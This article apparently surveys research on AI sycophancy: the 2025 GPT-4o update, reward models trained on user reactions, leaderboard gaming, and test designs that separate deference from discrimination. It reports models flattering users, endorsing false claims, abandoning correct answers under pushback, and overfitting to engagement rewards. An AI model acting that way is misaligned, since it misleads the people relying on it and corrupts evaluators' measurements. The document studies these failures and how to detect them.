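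LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of up to about 100 points, but they chose the spread of the variants' scores themselves. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive. In September 2025, LMArena also began marking a newly released model's scores as preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes.

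This answers the concern about luck but does less about the second reason. LMArena says openly that one purpose of the tests is to help companies find their best models. By this standard, the best model is the one voters like most, for whatever reason. A company that picks the most popular of 27 variants is applying best-of-N selection to whole models, with votes as the reward. Voters' preferences for length, warmth and agreement can all affect the choice, and fresh votes from people with the same preferences will confirm it. Commenting on an earlier reply from Arena, Willison similarly complained that the policy encourages companies to game the system and hides the scores of the models they discard.

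### Training on arena data

Companies can also train on the data they collect from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of all its data. To test how much such data might help, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter base model from Cohere, where several of them worked, on three mixtures with different shares of Arena battle data. They kept the amount of training the same, so the Arena data replaced other examples of instruction following, mathematics, code and multilingual text.

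The evaluation used ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

| Share of arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Singh and colleagues report the increase in win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% as a relative gain of 112%. By the formula for converting win rates, it equals about 200 rating points against this opponent. MMLU accuracy dropped by two points with 30% arena data and by less than one with 70%. With only one run per mixture, the results suggest no gain in general knowledge but don't show a clear loss.

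LMArena objects that the test used a fixed set of prompts and a model judge instead of human votes, so it doesn't support a claim about the live leaderboard. That is correct for the 112% figure, but later work by Arena itself makes the broader point harder to dismiss. In October 2026, it reported that an image generator trained on 5 million Arena votes, combined with rewards from explicit rubrics, had reached second place on the live text-to-image leaderboard. However, pleasing the viewer is much closer to the actual goal for images than it is for text.

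The Cohere experiment doesn't show what the model learned. Training on requests like those Arena users make should help with similar requests, and some of the gain may be real improvement that a multiple-choice test can't measure. The model may also have picked up a longer or friendlier style that GPT-4o rated higher. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, so the model never learned directly from votes. They didn't test whether it became more deferential.

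### Model judges that stand in for voters

Collecting votes takes days or weeks, so developers often use a model as the judge during training. AlpacaEval and ArenaHard both have a judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model and report a win rate. Scores on these tests can change a lot during preference tuning. For example, delta learning nearly tripled one model's AlpacaEval 2 score.

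Judges also favor long answers. Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Li and colleagues cite as a precedent for style control, fits a regression with a term for the difference in length. It then calculates the win rate the model would have had if the two answers were equally long. Like style control, this does not remove the credit a model gets for agreeing with the user.

Developers trust these tests largely because their rankings match Arena's. Singh and colleagues cite a correlation of 98.6% for ArenaHard. However, a high correlation is very little evidence of how a judge treats agreeing with the user. The models on a leaderboard differ widely in strength, so if agreeing is worth only a few points, a judge could reward or penalize it and still reproduce the overall order almost perfectly. Even a judge that matched Arena's votes might reward agreeing with the user, because the votes themselves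 may favor it.

Since July 2026 Arena has used AutoEval, a reward model trained on millions of users' votes and designed to match them as closely as possible. It predicts votes 8–10% more accurately than general-purpose judges such as GPT-5. When a new model comes out, AutoEval compares its answers to real prompts with those of other models, and the predicted votes produce a provisional score in under an hour. Arena tested AutoEval on models released after its training data ended, and the resulting ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the live one.

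A reward model that imitates voters this well should also imitate their faults. Shapira and colleagues measured how often three public reward models favored agreement, but nobody has published the same measurement for AutoEval. It would be useful because Arena recommends AutoEval for narrowing a large pool of candidate models before a full evaluation. A company could use it to select for voters' preferences among far more variants than the site could test with people.

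It is less clear whether general-purpose judges favor agreement. Recent research has focused on another bias, their preference for their own answers. In September 2026 Arena reported that model judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, point out that a strong model may favor its own answers because they are better. They add that earlier studies could not settle this because they relied mainly on subjective tasks. Studies of agreement would face the same problem, since the more agreeable answer may also be the better one.

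Using an answer key avoids this problem. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a test with two parts. The first has 16,038 pairs of answers with people's votes, and the second has 2,555 prompts with 32 answers each, all labeled correct or incorrect. A judge can therefore score well at predicting votes and badly at recognizing correct answers, or the reverse. If the prompts in the second part also included a user who confidently suggests a wrong answer, the change in the judge's accuracy would show how far it favors agreement.

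## Deployed assistants tuned on user feedback

People also react to replies inside the products, by giving a thumbs-up or a heart, or by coming back the next day. Companies that train on these reactions don't need leaderboard voters or paid raters. OpenAI suspects that such feedback contributed to the best-known case of sycophancy, a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

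OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

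OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short statement from that week, describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous" and attributes them to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on May 2, adds that besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

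OpenAI usually tests many small training changes separately, then combines the promising ones into a single model. This update combined changes to the use of feedback, memory and newer data, among others. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Training already used several other rewards, including ones for correct, helpful and safe answers.

The new version passed most of the checks before release. It generally did well on offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a small share of users the new model and compares their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the model seemed to like it. Safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might cause. No launch test measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing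 the risk for a while.

OpenAI has expert testers chat with each new model before release, and some had said that this one felt slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's changed tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable numbers and released the model because trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

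The company then promised to treat problems with a model's behavior as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned an optional early-testing phase for interested users, and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. It had also said in its first statement that it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. Weighing long-term satisfaction may not be enough, since people in controlled trials also said they would rather return to a flattering adviser.

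### What OpenAI established and what it suspected

OpenAI established that it had added the new reward, that its tests had missed the problem, and that the restored version gave more balanced replies. It was less certain about the cause. Its early assessment was that each change may have contributed, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI added that user ratings can favor agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

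This explanation is plausible, because changes that are harmless alone can be harmful together. When a developer adds rewards together, their tilts add up too. For example, if the existing reward has a tilt of −0.5, which favors correcting the user, and two new signals each add 0.3, then adding just one brings the total to −0.2, and light tuning still reduces agreement with false views. Adding both brings the total to +0.1, and tuning increases agreement. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's accounts give neither the weights of its rewards nor how strongly each favors agreement.

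OpenAI released all the changes together and reports no training runs that leave one out, so the incident can't show which of them mattered. The accounts also give no benchmark scores or rates of sycophancy for either version. A model can evidently pass capability tests and please trial users while becoming more sycophantic, but the incident doesn't show that one training change raised both scores and sycophancy, or that thumbs-up data alone would have caused the problem.

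### Heart reactions in Meta AI

Meta has run live tests that isolate the reward for users' reactions. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart reactions that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI assistant. About one reply in 1,000 gets a heart. The researchers chose hearts because hearts predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. Users whose share of first-day replies with a heart was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of staying, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up.

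Han and colleagues trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals. The researchers therefore expected it to be useful only for tone and style.

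The researchers then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. All three used the same helpfulness and safety rewards, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, and differed only in the weight on hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

| Result | No reward for hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies (approximate) | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
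| Mean helpfulness score from a reward model | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of harmless requests in offline tests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heavier weight raised the number of hearts by 28%. Han and colleagues report a 16% loss of helpfulness, but a percentage means little for a score with an arbitrary zero point. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.25 between two answers means raters would prefer the more helpful one about 56% of the time, so the loss was fairly modest. The helpfulness score is a reward model's estimate, not a test of knowledge or mathematics, so it doesn't show whether the model became less capable.

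The most heavily tuned model sometimes said goodbye in every reply, even to a user typing gibberish. This is a side effect of training on hearts, which users often give as they end a conversation. In the training data, replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. Both tuned versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

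Because these tests had a control group, the 28% increase almost certainly comes from the new reward. The 9.7% increase at the lower weight is less certain. Its confidence interval runs from about 1% to 19%, and the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many. Unlike the GPT-4o case, the experiment isolates a cause, but it doesn't measure sycophancy. Still, a reward that scores true and false answers almost equally does little to encourage corrections.

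### Training for engagement and retention

Another Meta team tuned models to keep people using them. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team measured engagement by how regularly people used the characters and, among those who used them at all, how much. In week-long A/B tests, seven of the eight versions released after the public launch improved on the version before. The largest gains were 8.8% in regularity of use and 19.4% in amount of use.

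The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. Nie and colleagues also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or write again within ten minutes, but judged these predictions unsuitable as a direct reward. Users tended to give the final answer a thumbs-up and leave clarifying questions unrated, so the thumbs-up predictor favored long answers over questions. Many also gave a thumbs-up when a conversation ended with thanks and good wishes. The team says that this reproduces the sycophancy problem seen in ChatGPT. They used the predictions only to help choose sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning.

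Too much optimization for engagement can reduce it. The reward model scored version 12 above the earlier model 70.7% of the time on user conversations, but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones. Emoji use jumped, and the amount of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team concluded that the model had overfitted to the reward and capped later win rates at 65%. This cap protects the engagement figures, but if users find agreement engaging, a model can become more sycophantic without exceeding it.

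Task scores fell in this project, whereas they rose in Olmo 3. Version 7 scored lower than the Llama 70B model it started from on all eight benchmarks in the comparison, including MATH (50.5 against 68.0), MMLU (79.5 against 83.6) and the programming test MBPP (66.6 against 86.0). Version 7 predates the public launch, so training on large-scale public traffic can't explain the drop. People preferred the characters' replies to GPT-4o's in 37.4% of comparisons for version 3 and 46.2% for version 7.

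Across all 15 versions, the share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%, and preachy replies became less common. Nie and colleagues don't report how often the characters endorsed false claims. Their other tests suggest that a model may learn habits from conversations as well as from its reward. When they hid emojis from the reward model, the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, apparently because the model being trained copied earlier turns.

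Other developers use retention, the share of users who come back after a given time. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) reports a three-week live test of a chatbot tuned on signals from users' behavior, with about 6,700 people in each group. Seven-day retention was 2.6 percentage points higher with the tuned chatbot than with the existing model, while time spent in conversation did not change. This is somewhat reassuring, because a chatbot that merely kept people talking would probably have increased that time.

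Developers can also optimize for retention without training a model. In *SAGE* (2026), an automated system rewrote the prompts of Ash, a mental health chatbot, over eight rounds. In each round, the developers tested the new prompts on users for about 48 hours and kept the version with the highest next-day retention. The measured gains add up to 29.4%, or an estimated 13.2% after correcting for versions that won partly by luck. This kind of selection could favor an agreeable version, as could choosing among leaderboard variants.

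Better retention isn't evidence of sycophancy, since people may return because a chatbot helps them, but it isn't always evidence of help either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) finds that conversations went on for more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told users they had grand significance. These are correlations, and people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have prompted such messages. Even so, a reward for long conversations could favor such messages.

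### Sycophancy results for newer models

Developers have reported large reductions in sycophancy since the GPT-4o incident. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists OpenAI's scores for GPT-5, where a lower score means less sycophancy. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence* reports that preliminary measurements on real users also showed a decrease. *R0057/2026-04-01/C018* (2026), an online assessment of companies' claims about sycophancy, includes Anthropic's comparison of its Claude 4.5 models with an earlier one. *Google Gemini sycophancy performance across models* (2026) quotes Google's claim about Gemini 3 from a launch announcement.

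| Model | Measure | Baseline | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, main version | OpenAI's offline sycophancy test | GPT-4o, 14.5 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, thinking version | OpenAI's offline sycophancy test | GPT-4o, 14.5 | 4 |
| GPT-5, main version | Prevalence in early live tests | Not given in Wizwand's table | Down 69% (free users) and 75% (paid users) |
| Claude 4.5 models | Petri, Anthropic's evaluation set | Claude Opus 4.1 | 70–85% lower |
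| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic's system-card assessment | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | "Markedly improved" |
| Gemini 3 | Not given in the quoted claim | Not given in the quoted claim | "Reduced sycophancy" |

These figures can't rank the companies, because each company measures sycophancy in its own way and compares a model with one of its own predecessors. A model that improves by 80% from a very sycophantic baseline may still agree more than one that improves by 20% from a less sycophantic baseline. The measures also use different scales. *The Granularity Gap* (Keough, 2026) audited three generations of Gemini and graded 8,830 responses on five-point scales, arguing that pass-or-fail tests hide milder forms of sycophancy.

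The most recent sycophancy result in the table is the improvement Anthropic reported for Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. The same assessment found slightly more "wet blanket" responses, Anthropic's term for replies that are too discouraging, dismissive or moralizing. We would expect this increase if training against sycophancy also made the model a little too negative, but it may have a separate cause. Developers who report only sycophancy would miss this kind of change.

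In July, Anthropic called Claude Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on an automated audit of many behaviors. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly regressed on overall misaligned behavior. Broad safety results like these don't show whether sycophancy increased or decreased.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The simulated user adapts to the model's replies, and the score is the share of assistant messages that comply with OpenAI's policies. The tests are relevant to some of the harms of the GPT-4o update, but a model could score well on them and still give in to a user on a factual question.

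OpenAI also tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to repeat the flagged ones. User complaints supply the difficult test cases, and a separate check determines whether the new answer is right. This use of feedback is probably safer than rewarding whatever users like, although users seldom flag errors they believe.

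### The demand for GPT-4o

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users objected, some asked for the older model back, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI had withdrawn the April update months earlier, so these users were not asking for that version. They may have missed GPT-4o's warmth, writing style or familiarity, as well as its agreement. People who complain are also a poor sample of all users.

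Some users dislike sycophancy when they notice it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), many users believed that ChatGPT's sycophancy was a deliberate business decision to keep people using it. Others attributed it to the training process or to users who want validation. It is therefore easier to show that users want a friendly assistant than that they want one that endorses mistakes.

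### User profiles can increase agreement without training

A change to memory could have made ChatGPT more agreeable even if OpenAI had not changed its rewards. Many assistants add a user profile or parts of earlier conversations to the prompt, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested how this affects 14 models from several companies. They wrote 3,298 messages for synthetic personas, each containing a claim that might invite unwarranted agreement. Every model received the same messages with and without the added context, and its weights stayed the same throughout.

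| Context before the user's message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the same persona | +6.97 points |
| The same profile, then a long conversation with that persona | +3.53 points |
| The same profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
| A long conversation containing personal context, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| A long technical conversation, without a profile | −1.45 points |

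A profile of a different persona made little difference, so the increase does not come simply from adding a profile. But a long conversation, of about 32,000 tokens, raised agreement even when it came from a different persona, so personal conversation itself seems to make models somewhat more agreeable. Placing a long conversation between the profile and the message weakened the profile's effect.

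All 14 models agreed inappropriately more often when given a matched profile. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini. Without added context, their rates of inappropriate agreement already ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. The profile's effect was almost the same for medium-stakes and high-stakes claims, so on average the models did not become more careful when a mistake would matter more.

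Without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0% from those who seemed most open to it. An assistant may therefore be least likely to correct the people who most need correction.

The experiment measures sensitivity to a profile and can't show how often the problem occurs in real products. Its personas are synthetic, and the researchers wrote each message to induce a model to agree with that persona. Real memories may be sparse, outdated or irrelevant. A matching profile may also make a claim seem more plausible, so part of the increase could come from the model misjudging the evidence.

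Still, only the context changes in the comparison, so it is better evidence of a cause than the GPT-4o incident, in which OpenAI changed the rewards and the use of memory at the same time.

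## How test suites can separate capability from accommodation

Companies that report less sycophancy in their models mostly measure it with their own tests. Ordinary capability tests can't replace these, because many reward a model for deferring to the user. How much they reward it depends largely on how often the simulated user is wrong.

### Formats that reward giving way

If the users in a test challenge the model only when it has made a mistake, and then supply the right answer, a model that accepts every challenge gets full marks. Arena's original steerability score had this problem.

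In *Check My Work?* (2025), simulated students asked five models questions from MMLU and mentioned a possible answer. The models were more likely to answer correctly when the student mentioned the right answer and much less likely when the student mentioned a wrong one, mostly because they switched to the student's suggestion. If the students had always mentioned the right answer, this switching would have looked like higher accuracy.

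Compliance tests are also one-sided if no request contains a false premise. Asked to give three reasons why the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, some models would invent three reasons and others would correct the mistake, but a test without such requests gives both the same score. Adding such requests doesn't help if the scoring program only counts the reasons, because the model that invents them then scores higher.

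An example shows how much the format matters. Two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly at first. Model A changes its answer after 90% of objections, whether or not the user is right. Model B changes its answer 60% of the time when the user is right and 10% when the user is wrong.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before any objection | 70 | 70 |
| User challenges only wrong answers and supplies the right one | 70 + 27 = 97 | 70 + 18 = 88 |
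| User also challenges right answers and suggests a wrong one | 7 + 27 = 34 | 63 + 18 = 81 |

Model A leads by 9 points in the one-sided test and trails by 47 in the two-sided one.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, found a real model more extreme than Model A. They tested ten models on SycoBench-600, a set of four-option questions. After the model answers, the user suggests a wrong answer if the model was right and the right answer if it was wrong. SmolLM3-3B initially answered 68.5% of the questions correctly, then accepted every suggestion. It would score 100% with users who corrected only its mistakes and 31.5% with users who disputed every answer.

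### Discrimination and readiness to yield

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study people who must decide whether a faint signal is present. It separates how well someone detects the signal from how ready they are to report one. Here the "signal" is a user who is right, and the "report" is giving way. Let H be the share of right objections to which the model gives way, and F the share of wrong objections to which it gives way. Then

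$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big(z(H) + z(F)\big)$$

The function z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(10%) is −1.28.

Signal detection theory assumes that each objection provides some amount of evidence that the model was wrong, and that the model yields when this evidence exceeds a threshold. *Discrimination*, d′, is the distance between the average evidence from correct objections and the average from incorrect ones. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. A negative c means that the model yields readily, and a positive c means that it is reluctant to yield.

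For Model A, both shares are 90%, so d′ is 0 and c is −1.28. For Model B, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(10%) is −1.28, so d′ is about 1.5 and c is about 0.5. If a developer trained Model A to give way to only 10% of objections, right or wrong, its c would rise to 1.28 and its d′ would still be 0. Model A would look much less sycophantic but would be no better at recognizing when a user is right.

The table shows each model's score in the two formats, calculated with these formulas from the rates that Nee and colleagues measured. Most of the models date from 2024 or 2025. The last three ran under stricter answer rules than the others, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

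| Model | Correct at first | Gives way, user right | Gives way, user wrong | One-sided score | Two-sided score | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.3% | 59.0% | 4.7% | 98.1% | 93.6% | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 79.9% | 8.3% | 96.6% | 89.7% | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92.9% | 82.2% | 19.4% | 98.7% | 80.7% | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.1% | 31.6% | 3.9% | 85.7% | 82.6% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
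| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 72.9% | 99.8% | 47.6% | 99.9% | 65.2% | 2.9 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 78.5% | 70.5% | 24.9% | 93.7% | 74.1% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 65.1% | 35.8% | 49.9% | 77.6% | 45.1% | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 68.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 31.5% | 0 | – |

GPT-4o mini and Qwen3-4B distinguish right suggestions from wrong ones about equally well, but Qwen3-4B gives up correct answers six times as often. A test with only wrong suggestions would make GPT-4o mini look far more trustworthy, even though most of the difference is due to how rarely it changes its answer at all. Gemma 3 4B changes its answer to match the user's more often when the user is wrong than when the user is right.

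The formulas become unstable when a rate is near 0% or 100%. Claude 3.5 Haiku has the highest d′ in the table because it rejected only about one of roughly 450 right suggestions. If it had rejected ten, its d′ would fall to about 2.1, below GPT-4o's. At exactly 100%, z is infinite, so researchers usually add half a case to each count, as in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of people guessing which teammates were AI. With that correction, SmolLM3-3B would get a d′ of about −0.2, only because it had more right answers to challenge than wrong ones. Evaluators should publish H and F alongside any d′.

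A model can also have a positive d′ without using the content of the user's objection. Models tend to be less confident in their wrong answers, so a model that changes its answer whenever its confidence is low will still discriminate fairly well. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that models were easier to sway when their first answer was wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) found the same for every model and style of rebuttal it tested.

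Researchers have applied signal detection to language models, though mostly on other tasks. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied when 44 open models treat an action as warranted. On one test of tool use, two models had almost the same accuracy, although one rarely called the tool and the other called it on most examples. Discrimination rose with size within a model family, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model fell on opposite sides of neutral. Dong and colleagues also shifted a model's criterion through training without a significant change in its discrimination. If the same is possible for deference, a developer could reduce a model's sycophancy score without improving its judgement.

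*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. Post-training lowered discrimination (d′) by an average of 0.34 when the models judged whether German texts were written by AI, but it fixed several models' poor answers about whether negated statements were true. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) found that sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, changes both discrimination and the criterion. Comparisons between checkpoints should therefore use the same temperature.

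Yang and colleagues measured both regressive and progressive changes, so their checkpoint results can be converted in the same way. At the DPO stage, Olmo 3's d′ fell from 0.45 to 0.21, while Tülu 3's rose from 0.50 to 0.91. In both models, c changed by at most 0.06, so on these questions preference tuning changed the models' discrimination but hardly changed how readily they yielded. These figures are approximate because the rates used to calculate them are approximate.

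### Neutral and opinionated versions of a prompt

Another common design is to ask a model the same question twice, once neutrally and once with the user's opinion. The neutral answer serves as a baseline. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) uses this design to separate models that abandon a correct answer under pressure from models that were wrong from the start.

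One correct answer is weak evidence of knowledge, especially on multiple-choice tests. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) estimate that lucky guesses make up about 12% of their models' correct answers on MMLU and up to 57% on GPQA, a harder science test. When told that several other models unanimously preferred a wrong answer, the 23 open models they tested gave up 54.8% of their correct GPQA answers. Among the correct answers the models had already kept after a single other model disagreed, they gave up only 34.4%.

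It is also unclear what a difference between the two versions measures. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four frontier models questions with a false claim attached and varied who made the claim. Claims attributed to an expert or a reference work swayed the models more than the user's claims did. Telling a model that only a private grader would see its answer made little difference, which is hard to explain if the model is trying to please the user. So part of what looks like sycophancy in the two-version comparison may be an ordinary tendency to use whatever the prompt contains. A third version that attributes the claim to an unnamed stranger would help separate that tendency from sycophancy. In the study, the models did follow the user's unsupported claims more often than a stranger's.

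Accommodation is even harder to detect on opinion questions, because they have no right answer. If a model agrees with a user about taxes, it may have given the same answer without knowing the user's view. Evaluators can ask the model the same question in prompts from users with opposite views and count how often its answer changes to match the user's, but this measures inconsistency and can't establish which answer was the mistake.

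Results from factual questions may not carry over to moral ones. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) nudged nine models towards better or worse answers and compared how often they followed each kind of nudge. The models scored 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral ones, where 1 means they followed both kinds equally often. More capable models were more selective on factual questions but not on moral ones.

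### SycEval's split and the choice of objection

SycEval counts progressive and regressive changes separately, which is clearly better than reporting a single rate. However, its headline figures are shares of all cases, so they depend on how often the models were right at first. In the worked example, Model A makes 27 progressive changes and 63 regressive ones. If it had answered only 30 questions correctly at first, the same behavior would produce 63 progressive changes and 27 regressive ones, and the model would seem mostly helpful. Dividing each count by the number of answers that could have changed in that direction solves this problem.

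A pooled agreement rate from SycEval also depends on its mix of early and late rebuttals. *PARROT* (2025), a later benchmark, reports that SycEval's early rebuttals produced more agreement than its late ones.

The wording of the objection can change which model looks most sycophantic. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) replayed conversations about moral dilemmas with eleven frontier models and changed only the user's follow-up, which either stated the opposite opinion or challenged the answer without stating one. Models that gave way to one opinion tended to give way to the others, and the same was true of the challenges. But how the models ranked under opposing opinions was almost unrelated to how they ranked under challenges, with an average correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opposing opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38 percentage points and Claude Haiku 4.5 by 13,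 while a mild challenge moved them by 5 and 22 points, respectively.

Testing with only one kind of objection can miss deference, as GPT-4o mini shows. It abandoned only 3.9% of its correct answers when the user suggested a wrong one. But when Nee and colleagues also tried vague doubt and appeals to authority, it abandoned about three in five of its correct answers under at least one of the three kinds of challenge. Olmo 3's large increase in deference likewise appeared only with objections that named no answer.

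Like Huang and Cai, Huang and Zhang subtract the rate at which a model changes its answer without any objection. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so up to 26% of the time on long arithmetic problems.

The choice of questions matters as well, because a test made up of easy facts could miss most of a model's deference. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), all eight models almost always held on to well-established facts, but they gave way more often on puzzles where the user's answer took more steps to refute. Huang and Zhang similarly found effects about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's answers varied from one attempt to the next.

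### How much the model may write

Many pushback tests allow only a letter or a short reply. In *Room to Reconsider*, Lee (2026) had a user tell four small open models, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" after both correct and incorrect answers, and varied how much the models could write before giving a final answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B on MMLU, with d′ calculated from the two rates.

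| Reply limit | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points | 0.2 |
| 1,024 tokens | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points | 0.9 |

The objection doesn't indicate which answers are wrong, so the improvement must come from the model's own reconsideration. The longer limit also raised the share of right answers abandoned, so a test of sycophancy alone would have shown a worse result. OLMo 2 7B never changed its answer when Lee made it reply immediately, but with full replies it abandoned 19.7% of its right answers.

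Lee also derives when an objection helps overall. If a is the share of answers that were right at first, accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)H - aF$$

Objections therefore raise accuracy only if a is below H/(H + F). This limit is 50% for Model A and 86% for Model B. At a starting accuracy of 70%, A loses 36 points and B gains 11. But even Model B would lose accuracy if it started at 90%, because it would have few mistakes to fix. A fall in accuracy after pushback may therefore depend as much on the difficulty of the test as on the model.

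### Graders that check the user's claim

If a question has no answer key, a person or a model has to judge the reply. SycoDrift, the test set that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built for their experiments with user profiles, uses the same language-model grader as their study of preference data. The grader considers whether the user's claim is, for example, valid, invalid, contested or based on values. A reply counts as inappropriate agreement if it fails to challenge a claim that needed correction.

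Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared the grader's labels with people's twice. Three of the researchers labeled 299 replies separately and then discussed their disagreements, and the grader matched the majority on 275 of the replies (92%). Five experts labeled another 99 replies, and the grader matched their labels on 92.9%. The judge in *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how models use long-term memories, matched people's pass-or-fail labels on only 78% of 50 examples.

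Even so, an error rate of about 7% is larger than some of the effects the grader has measured, including the three-point gap between models trained with emphasized and suppressed rubrics. Random errors mostly cancel out when researchers compare two large groups of replies, but errors that depend on tone may not, because the grader could make more of them on a warmer model's replies. With only 99 examples, the true rate of agreement with the experts could plausibly be from 86% to 97%. The grader assessed each claim only once, so the results don't show how much its verdicts vary from run to run.

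A more basic weakness is that SycoDrift barely tests for unwarranted pushback. The grader can label a response as a strong challenge to a valid claim, but this doesn't affect the rate of inappropriate agreement. The test set also has no claims labeled "valid", only invalid, contested or unverifiable ones. A model that challenged every user would therefore get an excellent score. A test in which users object only to mistakes has the opposite problem.

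The judge may also share the bias it is supposed to detect. A preference-tuned judge may accept a confident user's claim, or count a gentle evasion as an adequate correction. Labeling the claims in advance, as SycoDrift does, reduces the first risk but not the second. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that researchers typically rely on judges that nobody has checked against people's perception of sycophancy.

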